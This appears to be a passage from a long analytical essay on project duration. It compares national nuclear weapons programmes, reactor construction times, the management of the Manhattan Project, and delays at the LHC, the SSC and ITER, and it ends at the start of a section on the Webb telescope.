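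Air strikes had mixed effects. The 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam to start a dedicated project, so Hymans regards it as a mistake. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) agrees in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret programme where none had existed, but adds that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor site apparently ended that project or set it back badly. Sabotage came too late to explain the general pattern. The best-known case, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iranian equipment in 2010.

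Weaker industry is a harder explanation for Hymans to dismiss. He points out that countries that built the bomb had an average income per person of $3,773 when they started, against $5,520 for those that failed (in 1990 dollars). But income is a poor measure of industrial skill in oil states such as Libya, which could afford laboratories but had few people to staff them. The figures are evidence against a shortage of money as the cause, but a shortage of engineers remains a serious possibility.

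Urgency probably mattered too. Fuhrmann argues that nobody can explain the speed of the American project without the Second World War, and that Brazil's need for a bomb faded as its security improved. Braut-Hegghammer found that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made nuclear weapons the top priority. Hymans's best counterexample is France, which took about six years although several prime ministers tried to bury the decision. He also argues that leaders often lose interest because a project is going badly, which would reverse cause and effect. The French case shows that constant enthusiasm at the top isn't necessary, but not that urgency makes no difference.

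Foreign help and espionage should have made later projects faster, but some of the early ones had the best help. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and Soviet spies had reported from inside it, so the first three successes in Hymans's table were not independent. Hymans thinks foreign help benefits well-run projects much more than badly run ones, and can even do harm. For example, Yugoslavia sent young scientists to train in the West, and many stayed there. Fuhrmann doubts that this was common, and thinks Iraq and Libya would have done better with more foreign training.

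These explanations are hard to separate because most later countries had weaker institutions and less industry than the early ones and also faced more outside opposition. Seventeen cases are too few to estimate the effect of each factor, even with a better measure of management.

### Nuclear power stations

Power reactors have clearer dates than secret weapons projects. Their construction time usually runs from the first concrete for the reactor building to the first grid connection, and excludes earlier planning and licensing. The reactors below are individual examples, not national averages.

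| Country | Reactor | First concrete | Connected to the grid | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Point Beach 1 | July 1967 | Nov 1970 | 3.3 |
| United States | Vogtle 1 | Aug 1976 | March 1987 | 10.7 |
| United States | Vogtle 3 (AP1000 design) | March 2013 | March 2023 | 10.0 |
| France | Gravelines 1 | Feb 1975 | March 1980 | 5.1 |
| France | Chooz B1 | Jan 1984 | Aug 1996 | 12.7 |
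| France | Flamanville 3 (EPR design) | Dec 2007 | Dec 2024 | 17.0 |
| South Korea | Hanul 5 | Oct 1999 | Dec 2003 | 4.2 |
| South Korea | Shin Kori 3 | Oct 2008 | Jan 2016 | 7.2 |
| South Korea | Shin Hanul 1 | July 2010 | June 2022 | 11.9 |
| China | Ling Ao 3 | Dec 2005 | July 2010 | 4.6 |
| China | Sanmen 1 (AP1000 design) | April 2009 | June 2018 | 9.2 |
| China | Taishan 1 (EPR design) | Nov 2009 | June 2018 | 8.6 |
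| China | Fuqing 5 | May 2015 | Nov 2020 | 5.6 |
| China | Zhangzhou 1 | Oct 2019 | Nov 2024 | 5.1 |

Like bomb projects, reactor construction in the United States, France and South Korea became much slower over time. These countries have capable governments and long experience of nuclear engineering, so weak institutions can't be the general reason later attempts at the same goal take longer.

China provides the best evidence of how much time a familiar design saves, because its builders worked on several designs in the same period. Reactors that had evolved from ones the builders already knew took about five years to build, while the first examples of two imported designs, the American AP1000 and the French EPR, took about nine. An unfamiliar design therefore seems to have added roughly four years. Novelty alone added less time. Fuqing 5, the first reactor of the new Chinese Hualong One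 design, took only 5.6 years.

France's experience is similar but less clear. Gravelines 1 belonged to a long series of near-identical reactors. Chooz B1 was the first of four reactors with a new design, each of which took about nine to thirteen years to build. By then, however, France had more generating capacity than it needed, so the national electricity company had less reason to hurry.

Lost experience is often blamed for the slow construction of Flamanville 3, an EPR that France began more than 16 years after its previous reactor. China's Taishan 1, of the same basic design, started two years later and finished six and a half years earlier, which would put the delay from lost experience at about eight years. The difference was much smaller with the AP1000. Before Vogtle 3, the United States had not started any reactor it went on to finish since the 1970s, yet Vogtle 3 took less than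 a year longer than China's Sanmen 1. In both pairs, the later project could learn from the earlier one's mistakes. This favoured China with the EPR and the United States with the AP1000, so the true delay from lost experience probably lies between the two figures.

The effect of regulation on construction time is easiest to see in South Korea, because its builders never stopped work. Shin Hanul 1 used the same design as Shin Kori 3 and should have benefited from repetition, but it took almost five years longer. South Korea had discovered forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and a 2016 earthquake led to further safety checks. The regulator licensed Shin Hanul 1 in July 2021, more than a year after its builders had essentially finished, so licensing accounted for at least a year of the delay.

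After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators demanded changes to reactors under construction, including Vogtle 1. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also gave American companies reasons to delay, so the jump in construction time from three years to nearly eleven cannot be attributed to regulation alone.

Construction times also omit reactors that were never finished. Work on two AP1000s in South Carolina began in the same year as work on Vogtle 3, and their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

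## The Manhattan Project

The American bomb project was the fastest of the 17 that Hymans compared, and the only one whose leaders started without knowing that a bomb would work. Its history is detailed enough to show what delayed the work at each stage and which of the managers' shortcuts saved time.

### Three slow years

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb into three periods. For about half a year the US government had no serious involvement. For the next three years it made a minor commitment, spending about $15 million in total. In the last three years it spent more than a hundred times as much.

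The physics started much faster. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which uranium nuclei split and release energy. After the news became public in January, several physicists realised within about a week of one another that each split might release neutrons that would split more nuclei, in a chain reaction. But a chain reaction would not necessarily make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to build the first reactor, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The government's Uranium Committee, which first met that October under the physicist Lyman Briggs, therefore had some reason to be cautious.

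A British estimate ended the caution. In July 1941, the British committee that expected a bomb in about two years also estimated that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough for a weapon, which existing aircraft could therefore carry. According to Gosling, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant saw a draft that month and acted on it at once. According to Ord, however, Briggs filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. Both accounts could be true, since Bush and Briggs may have had separate copies.

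The calculation needed a few good physicists and very little money. Refugee scientists in Britain had begun it in 1940, so the American programme could perhaps have grown a year earlier if officials had seen the calculation's importance then. However, a country still at peace might not have paid for a larger programme.

Even after the United States entered the war, the programme lost part of 1942 to indecision. The Army's first director, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee, although the scientists pressed him to buy it immediately. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

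### The factor of ten

The planners knew of two materials that could power a bomb, and both were very hard to produce. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate it using a weight difference of about 1%. Plutonium is an artificial element that forms when uranium sits in a reactor, and chemists can then extract it. When Groves took over, nobody had run a reactor, and the world's supply of pure plutonium was a microscopic sample made that August.

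Nobody knew how much fissile material a bomb needed. On 5 October 1942 Groves asked scientists at the University of Chicago how accurate their estimate was. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him it was correct within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. In a passage of his memoirs quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

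Planners could not choose the right size for a factory because they did not know how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. In November 1941 Arthur Compton's committee estimated the amount at between 2 and 100 kilograms. An early plan for one of the uranium plants aimed to produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, 2 kilograms would take 20 days and 100 kilograms would take almost three years.

By late 1942 physicists thought a bomb would need about twice as much material as they had believed six months earlier. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, warned Groves that the requirement had tripled. Groves doubled the size of the plant. This was one reason the project cost far more than expected, although better management could not have determined how much material a bomb needed.

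### Groves's shortcuts

On the same day he heard about the factor of ten, Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design. He told them that even wrong decisions were better than none. Their main choice, a reactor cooled by helium, turned out to be wrong. By February 1943 engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the reactors, had concluded that a water-cooled design was more practical. The mistake did little harm because nobody had started building the full-size reactors.

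Groves and Bush also pursued several production methods at once. Conant had pointed out in May 1942 that the methods all looked equally promising but could finish six months or a year apart because of unforeseen delays. Dropping some of them early might mean unknowingly backing a slow one. In November the managers kept three:

- **Gaseous diffusion**, which pumps uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily.
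- **Electromagnetic separation**, which uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, so that the lighter ones land in a different place.
- **Reactors**, which make plutonium.

The managers pursued several methods of separating uranium in parallel but still discarded the best one. They cancelled a fourth method, the centrifuge, because parts of the prototype kept failing. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams had committed too quickly to one basic design.

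The third shortcut was to overlap research, design and construction. Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants on 1 December 1942, one day before Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction. He later wrote that he had decided almost from the beginning to "abandon completely all normal orderly procedures" in developing the plants.

Engineers normally build a small pilot plant before a full-size one. Groves skipped this step for electromagnetic separation. In January 1943 he told the astonished contractors to have the first unit of 96 tanks running by 1 July, although the design of the tanks was still changing. The unit was not ready for trial runs until the autumn, and then its tanks leaked, its welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited its magnet coils. In December Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer.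 The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

Skipping the pilot for the electromagnetic plant probably still saved time. DuPont's pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about nine months from breaking ground to first operation. If an electromagnetic pilot had taken as long and the main plant had waited for it, the delay would have been more than four months. The comparison is rough because the two machines were very different.

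Groves also used the government's authority to get land, materials and labour quickly. About 3,000 people in Tennessee left their homes within weeks to make room for Oak Ridge. At Hanford, the site of the plutonium plants in Washington State, the Army settled with landowners out of court because it valued time more than money. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Treasury lent the project almost 15,000 tons of silver to use instead.

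Even with high priority, the project was short of electronic parts and skilled workers, so managers had to decide which jobs could wait. In the summer of 1943 DuPont stopped work on Hanford's chemical plants, which would extract the plutonium, and moved the workers to the first reactor. The pause probably caused no delay, because the builders had finished two of the extraction buildings by the time the reactor discharged its first irradiated uranium on 25 December 1944.

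### Costs and workforce

According to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), Bush guessed in a December 1942 report that the project would cost $400 million. Gosling gives the figure in Bush's report as $500 million. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, four to five times as much.

| Where the money went | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
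| Oak Ridge, electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| Oak Ridge, everything else | 10% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Air Force bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

These shares come from Ord. Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 80% of the money.

In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Many workers left because conditions were poor, so by Ord's count about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of well over 600,000. Construction took about two thirds of both the money and the labour.

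The United States could easily afford the Manhattan Project during a world war. Spending on the project peaked at about 0.4% of national income in 1944, and its total cost equalled nine days of American war spending. Scientists were harder to find. They cost little to employ, but radar and other military work needed them too, and training new physicists took longer than the war lasted.

### The crisis of 1944

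By the spring of 1944 both routes to a bomb were in trouble. On the uranium side, the electromagnetic plant was producing much less than its designers had expected, and nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion. The laboratory did have a promising design for a uranium bomb, the gun, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

The plutonium route had the opposite problem. In April Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the pilot reactor, and an impurity made it split spontaneously five times as often as the tiny amounts tested before. In a gun, this plutonium would start reacting too early and the bomb would fizzle. Further tests confirmed this, and on 17 July the managers stopped work on the plutonium gun. According to Lenfle, the project then had no bomb design that could use plutonium, and no workable material for the design it did have.

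The pilot reactor was worth building. Los Alamos did not receive plutonium from Hanford until February 1945, so without the pilot it might have learned of the impurity ten months later than it did. Building the pilot reactor may well have saved more time than the managers gained by skipping another pilot stage.

Thermal diffusion rescued the uranium side of the project, although officials had considered it in 1940, 1942 and 1943 and never adopted it as a main route. The physicist Philip Abelson was using the method, in which lighter atoms drift towards the hot wall of a tall pipe, to separate uranium for the Navy. It could not produce weapons-grade uranium by itself, but in 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for slight enrichment and feeding the result into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant about 21 times the size of Abelson's.

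Managers at Oak Ridge then connected the rival methods in series, sending uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Each plant worked best at a different level of enrichment, and the electromagnetic units collected more uranium-235 when their feed was already enriched. Lenfle notes that this was possible because all three methods made the same product, so one method's output could feed the next. Two half-finished reactor designs could not have been combined in this way.

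At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer took about two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion, a design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion suited impure plutonium because it works faster than a gun-type design. A small group had been studying it as a backup since 1943, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing. But the implosion researchers lacked theoretical knowledge, adequate instruments and an established organisation, according to Gillier and Lenfle in *Experimenting in the Unknown*.

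In case the bad news was wrong, Oppenheimer also told Groves that the staff should wind down the plutonium gun so that, for the next month, they could restart it with no more than a month's delay. Meanwhile, Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos and hired every machinist he could find. Many of these scientists already knew the project and probably needed little training, so they may have been an exception to Brooks's law, under which late additions slow the work.

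Another scare came in September, when the first Hanford reactor started up and then lost power within a day. Xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes as a safety margin, despite complaints from scientists that the company was too cautious and was wasting time. Filling these tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon, which prevented what could have been a long delay.

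In August 1944 Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable, with implosion bombs due between April and June 1945 if experiments went well, and a uranium bomb due by 1 August. The implosion test took place on 16 July, about two weeks late, and the uranium bomb was ready in time for its use on 6 August. This timetable was far more accurate than the forecasts of 1941 and 1942, partly because Groves now knew roughly how much material he needed and which designs might work. He was also somewhat lucky, since several of the plants he was counting on were still in serious trouble when he made the forecast.

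### What held up the bomb

The chronology suggests that the critical path moved several times.

| Period | What most limited progress | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 to mid-1941 | Doubt that a usable bomb was possible | The British calculation |
| Mid-1941 to late 1942 | Decisions about methods, sites and command | War, Army control and Groves's appointment |
| Late 1942 to early 1944 | Building the production plants and getting them to run | Concurrency and priority for materials |
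| Spring 1944 to early 1945 | Uranium enrichment on one route, implosion on the other | Combined methods and the reorganisation of Los Alamos |
| Early 1945 to July 1945 | Deliveries of both materials, and final work on implosion | Fixed designs and better-running plants |

More money would have done little in the first period, when officials did not yet have a reason to spend it. Money helped most in the third, when there were factories to build. In the fourth, it could pay for another enrichment plant, but more of it would not have given scientists an understanding of implosion.

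According to Ord, the project finished its first uranium and plutonium bombs within three days of each other, not counting the device tested in July. In hindsight, pursuing both routes made little difference to the date of the first bomb, because either route alone would probably have produced one by early August 1945. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route. But in July 1944 nobody could have said which route would fail, so having a second one was valuable as insurance.

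### Breaking the rules of project management

Modern project managers usually define the goal and the system at the start, then carry out the work in stages, with a formal decision before each new stage. *Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) argues that the Manhattan Project, which helped to establish project management as a profession, did nearly the opposite. Its managers did not know at the start what they would build. They tried several solutions at once and changed them as they learned.

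Quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, Lenfle and Loch say that experienced project managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked. They trace the change in attitudes to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's Defense Department made control the main aim of project management. NASA and the Project Management Institute, a professional body, later spread this approach.

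In 1944, Groves and Oppenheimer moved staff between parallel approaches, combined approaches, and added one that they had earlier left out. Models such as Nelson's do not account for this, because they treat the approaches as competitors from which the manager eventually picks a winner. Lenfle concludes that the benefit of pursuing several approaches went beyond the chance that one of them would succeed unaided. However, someone had to understand all the approaches and have the power to rearrange them, and few people besides Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole project.

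This account convincingly explains why the project recovered, but it is weaker as general advice because it relies heavily on successes. Among the weapons programmes GAO reviewed, those that began with immature technology had much larger cost increases than the rest. Groves's impossible deadline for the electromagnetic plant resembles the 45 days Hussein Kamel gave his engineers in Iraq. Both led to rushed work and broken equipment, but Groves had other methods under way and some of the world's best industrial firms to make repairs.

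The Manhattan Project also differed less from modern practice than Lenfle and Loch suggest. Its managers held formal reviews in late 1942 before committing to full-size plants. In early 1945 they fixed both bomb designs, and Oppenheimer set up a committee to keep the implosion work on schedule. The managers were most flexible while they lacked basic information and became more conventional once they had it. That seems a better rule for other programmes than strict phases or constant improvisation.

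### A poor model for other goals

Wellerstein found that somebody called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for purposes that included cancer, fusion power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He considers the original a bad example to follow because it was secret, far over budget and barely accountable to anyone, and its leaders gave little thought to the long-term consequences. Most of these objections concern how the project was governed, but some of the conditions he dislikes also helped its managers to work quickly.

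Secrecy helped protect the project from funding delays. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. Funding rose with costs, and Groves never had to stop work to wait for a yearly budget. A civilian programme in a democracy would struggle to copy this arrangement and probably should not try.

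Secrecy also caused delays. Los Alamos had trouble getting supplies because its purchasing system had to hide what the laboratory was doing. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb programme, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's work for the Navy until Oppenheimer wrote to him in 1944. Soviet spies still got into the project.

The war gave the managers urgency and access to industry. DuPont, for instance, built the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar. The urgency came largely from fear of a German bomb, though it turned out that Germany never made a comparable effort. A later essay, *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (Lenfle and Loch, 2017), accepts that some of the old methods might not work today, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy.

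The war also made waste acceptable. The project's managers built heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for their reactors, and paid for two complete routes to a bomb. A hospital system or energy ministry that spent five times its budget on overlapping solutions would probably lose its funding before any of them worked.

The most important condition may have been that the main principles were already known. Before the Army took over, physicists had discovered fission, understood how a chain reaction might work and identified several ways to make fissile material. They still had a great deal to learn, but most of it concerned quantities and engineering. The 80% of spending that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford mostly paid for building and running factories. A programme cannot use that kind of spending until its leaders know what the factories should make.

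Finally, the project was lucky. Hitler's persecution had driven many of Europe's best physicists to America. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without three particular experts, and two of them, John von Neumann and Edward Teller, were émigrés from Hungary. A small piece of bad luck did great damage to the German programme. Its scientists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

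The Americans benefited from one of their mistakes. Ord suggests that if they had understood the impurity in plutonium from the start, they might have judged the problem too hard and abandoned that route. By the time they understood it, they had nearly finished the first Hanford reactor and already had a group working on implosion.

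## The Large Hadron Collider and other large research instruments

Managers of large research instruments often have to stop work and wait for next year's budget, because governments usually fund the instruments year by year and several governments may share the bill. The managers of the Manhattan Project never had to wait in this way. Four instruments show how such funding affects the length of a programme: the LHC, ITER, the Webb telescope and the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), an American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993.

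### The LHC before approval

Physicists held the first official LHC workshop in March 1984, and CERN's council approved construction in December 1994. For most of that decade, CERN was building or running another machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), in the tunnel that the LHC needed. LEP also had priority in CERN's budget. Earlier approval would have led to an earlier LHC only if CERN had also been willing to close LEP sooner.

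The magnets weren't ready either. The LHC steers its protons with 1,232 large superconducting magnets, which carry huge currents without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them close to absolute zero. According to Physics Today (1997), a string of these magnets sustained 8.36 tesla in a test in December 1994, about the field the LHC needs at full energy. The council approved the machine that same month, so it is hard to tell whether technology or politics set the date.

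Negotiation took about six months. At the June 1994 meeting of CERN's council, Germany and the United Kingdom would not yet approve the LHC. According to Hansard (1994), a British minister told Parliament that the main obstacle was whether France and Switzerland, which host CERN, would make an extra contribution. The council approved the project that December, but according to Europhysics News (1995), it froze members' contributions for three years and allowed rises of only 1% a year after that.

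### The arithmetic of a yearly ceiling

A programme that costs C in total and can spend at most B a year takes at least C/B years, however fast its engineers work. In 1994 CERN put the cost of the LHC at 2,660 million Swiss francs. To start physics in 2002, CERN needed 500 million more than it expected to receive between 1995 and 2005. Its expected budgets could therefore cover about 2,160 million francs over those eleven years, or 196 million a year. At that rate the LHC would take 2,660/196 = 13.6 years.

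| Case | Total cost, CHF million | Spending per year, CHF million | Minimum years | Earliest finish, starting in January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending needed to meet the 2002 target | 2,660 | 333 | 8.0 | end of 2002 |
| Expected budgets plus 500 million | 2,660 | 242 | 11.0 | end of 2005 |
| Expected budgets alone | 2,660 | 196 | 13.6 | mid-2008 |
| Extra 500 million, and costs rise by 850 million | 3,510 | 242 | 14.5 | mid-2009 |
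| Expected budgets alone, and costs rise by 850 million | 3,510 | 196 | 17.9 | late 2012 |

These figures are rough because they assume even spending and no loans, but they show why CERN could not have met its 2002 target without new money, even if every magnet had worked the first time.

The council first planned to build the LHC in two stages. CERN would start running it in 2004 at reduced energy, with a third of the main magnets missing, and add the rest by 2008. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* calls this plan "largely impractical". The cancellation of the SSC helped CERN avoid this, because it left the LHC as the only route to higher energies for physicists everywhere. Canada, India, Japan and Russia agreed to contribute, and in December 1996 the council decided to build the whole machine in one stage, by 2005. The table gives the same finishing date for expected budgets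 plus 500 million francs.

Some of the gain disappeared at once. In August 1996 Germany had announced that it needed to pay less. Other members objected to a special reduction for Germany, and the council ended up cutting everyone's contributions, which left CERN with a faster schedule and less income from its members.

### From the cost crisis to the first physics

In late 2000 CERN had to choose between its two colliders, LEP and the LHC. LEP's physicists had seen possible signs of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, and wanted another year to check. In *CERN in the year 2000*, a presentation to the council, the director-general Luciano Maiani (2000) estimated that this would cost 110 million francs and delay the LHC by about a year. Only 40 million francs of that cost was for running LEP, and the rest was for penalties and rescheduling. CERN closed LEP, and physicists later found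 the Higgs boson at the LHC, at a different mass.

The following September, CERN's managers revealed that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than the 2.6 billion allotted. They blamed the lack of contingency in the original budget, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). The magnets probably account for a minority of the increase, although Physics World said they had pushed the project over budget. *Cost* (2008), a blog summary, puts the overrun at 480 million francs for the accelerator and 50 million for the experiments, of which the magnets accounted for 180 million. It also mentions trouble digging one of the caverns and a cut in CERN's budget.

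The magnets were expensive to manufacture, but they worked. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* reported that external reviewers were confident the LHC was technically sound. When the yearly budget is fixed, a higher cost delays completion. An extra 850 million francs would take three and a half years to pay off at 242 million a year. The planned finish moved by only about two years, from 2005 to April 2007, because CERN moved money and staff from its other research. About 1,200 employees demonstrated in the streets during a council meeting. The theorist Alvaro De Rújula warned against turning the laboratory into "a mere accelerator-building company", according to Physics Today's *CERN outlines plan to pay for LHC*.

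Late parts and slow installation then pushed the start into 2008. In March 2007, for example, the supports of a focusing magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test. The first beam went round the ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical joint between two magnets failed. An electric arc punctured the helium enclosure, tonnes of helium escaped, and the pressure damaged dozens of magnets.

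Repairs took until November 2009. When physics began in March 2010, CERN ran the LHC at half its design energy because engineers did not trust the remaining joints. The joint that failed was much simpler than the magnets it connected, so the accident was mainly a failure of production and inspection, although better protection would have limited the damage.

| Stage | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
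| Workshop in 1984 to approval in 1994 | 10.7 years | LEP's use of the tunnel and the budget, magnet development and, in the last six months, negotiation |
| Target moves from 2002 to 2005 | 3 years | Fixed yearly budget |
| Target moves from 2005 to April 2007 | about 2 years | Higher production and construction costs under a fixed budget |
| April 2007 to first beam in September 2008 | 1.4 years | Late production and installation |
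| First beam to physics in March 2010 | 1.5 years | Faulty joint |

By this count, money accounts for about five of the eight years between the original target and the start of physics. That may be an overestimate, because CERN's factories and suppliers never had to show that they could meet the 2002 date, and they might have missed it even with unlimited funds.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

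Congress gave the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) about half a billion dollars a year in the early 1990s, much more than CERN could afford to spend each year on the LHC. The SSC was to have an 87-kilometre ring in Texas and reach 40 TeV, nearly three times the energy of the LHC. Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

Early descriptions of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) put its price at a little over $4 billion, according to *Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal that the American Institute of Physics published days after the project was cancelled. By then estimates had passed $10 billion, partly because the design had changed. Roy Schwitters, the SSC's director, told the Texas television station KIII that widening the opening for the beam by one centimetre had added $1 billion.

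Nobody had counted some of the other costs, though they had been there from the start. Schwitters said that the first designers left out important parts of the project because they assumed it would be built at Fermilab, near Chicago. *The Supercollider That Never Was*, an article on the project's collapse, cites an Energy Department report listing further omissions: $500 million for detectors, $400 million for early operations, $118 million for the department's own management and $60 million for land. These total almost $1.1 billion, or about a quarter of the early price.

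The same report found that the SSC's managers never fully implemented a system to track cost and schedule, so large overruns stayed hidden. Energy Department officials wanted stricter management than particle physicists were used to, and the two groups clashed over who should run the project. The project lost much of the original design group's knowledge when a new laboratory took over, according to *Tunnel Visions*, a Physics Today review of a history of the SSC. Riordan (2016), who co-wrote that history, concludes in *A bridge too far* that the project was more than American particle physicists could manage, and that they could have built a smaller collider much more easily.

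Poor management seems to have contributed to the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, but it cannot be the whole reason. The LHC survived even though its costs rose by a third and reviewers blamed its managers too. CERN already had a working laboratory and a tunnel, which made its project smaller. Its funding was also steadier, and no single parliament could cancel the project in an annual vote. When the council approved the LHC, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, then CERN's director-general, called the decision "a 20-year commitment" (CERN, 1994).

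The SSC needed new money from Congress every year. The House of Representatives voted to end it in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In 1993 the House prevailed. The longer a programme takes, the more of these votes it must survive. If, for illustration, it has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Spending slowly to satisfy a legislature can therefore make cancellation more likely. CERN's fixed budget slowed the LHC, but because of the commitment behind that budget, a cost crisis delayed the project by about two years rather than ending it.

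### ITER and the problem of parts from seven members

ITER's members contribute mostly parts rather than cash. Europe pays for almost half of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. Each member orders its parts from its own suppliers, and the ITER Organization in France assembles them. This arrangement helps firms in every member country learn to build fusion machines. It also means the people responsible for finishing ITER don't control most of the spending.

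This system caused problems with the vacuum vessel, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber that will surround the hot fuel. The vessel consists of nine sectors, and the original plan gave seven to Europe and two to South Korea. According to *Pull together for fusion*, a critique of the system, the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and each had to make and test its own mock-ups. A change to one component forced changes to others, which the ITER Organization had to negotiate with members and suppliers. This back-and-forth had cost tens of millions of euros by the time of the article.

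Before installation, workers also have to combine each sector with thermal panels from South Korea and a pair of magnet coils from Europe or Japan, according to ITER (2025). A delay by any of these suppliers can hold up the finished module. South Korea eventually took on four of the nine sectors. The last of Europe's five was due in September 2026, more than four years after workers lowered the first completed module into place.

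By 2013 ITER's expected completion had slipped from 2016 to 2020. That year a management assessment team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project "could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported that ITER would carry out all 11 of the team's recommendations, which included replacing the director-general and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. The team also called for a realistic schedule and less bureaucracy, according to a summary by Fusion Power Associates, an American fusion group.

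GAO found that the US Energy Department could not set a firm baseline for its share of ITER, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule. New managers could improve that schedule, but ITER's members still held the contracts.

The next major delay is harder to blame on the treaty. In late 2021, tests revealed leaks in a thermal shield, which helps keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. Chlorine left over from silver-plating had slowly cracked the cooling pipes. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* attributes this mainly to the way the designers had attached the pipes, which made it impossible to wash the residue away. Engineers also found that welding had distorted the first three vessel sectors, so the automatic tools for joining them might not fit.

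South Korea had supplied both the thermal panels and those three sectors, since no European sector reached the site until October 2024. So the faults can't have come from a mismatch between European and Korean methods. They look more like the ordinary problems of making very large, precise objects for the first time.

*Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and other engineers at ITER, describes the repairs. Workers lifted the first module back out of the pit and took it apart. They replaced the pipes with ones made of more corrosion-resistant steel, and rebuilt and machined the edges of the vessel sectors. ITER also pursued parallel approaches by starting to make two replacement shields while it repaired two others, in case the repairs failed. Some panels then corroded further when they stood in humid air at a port after a customs inspection. The recovery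 took about three years.

ITER's 2024 schedule, under which research starts in 2034, includes more safeguards against faults of this kind. Engineers will test some of the magnets at their operating temperature before installation and fit a temporary inner wall to protect the vessel during early experiments, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the cost of the delay at €5 billion. He would not give a total for the project because contributions in kind are complex, Physics World reported. In October 2025, European auditors estimated that Europe's share of the cost alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026).

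Assembly has since gone well. The sector modules are on the critical path (ITER, 2025). Workers lowered the seventh of nine into the pit on 25 and 26 November 2026, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side at the tightest points. The project was about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, and the last two modules should be in place by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

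This is good evidence that repetition and clearer planning help. However, ITER is ahead of a schedule that its managers drew up after learning of the faults, and workers still have to weld the nine sectors into one airtight chamber.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope had one lead agency and one main contractor, so treaty politics can't explain most of its delays. Independent reviews in 2010 and 2018 reached different conclusions about the causes, largely because they covered different stages of the work.

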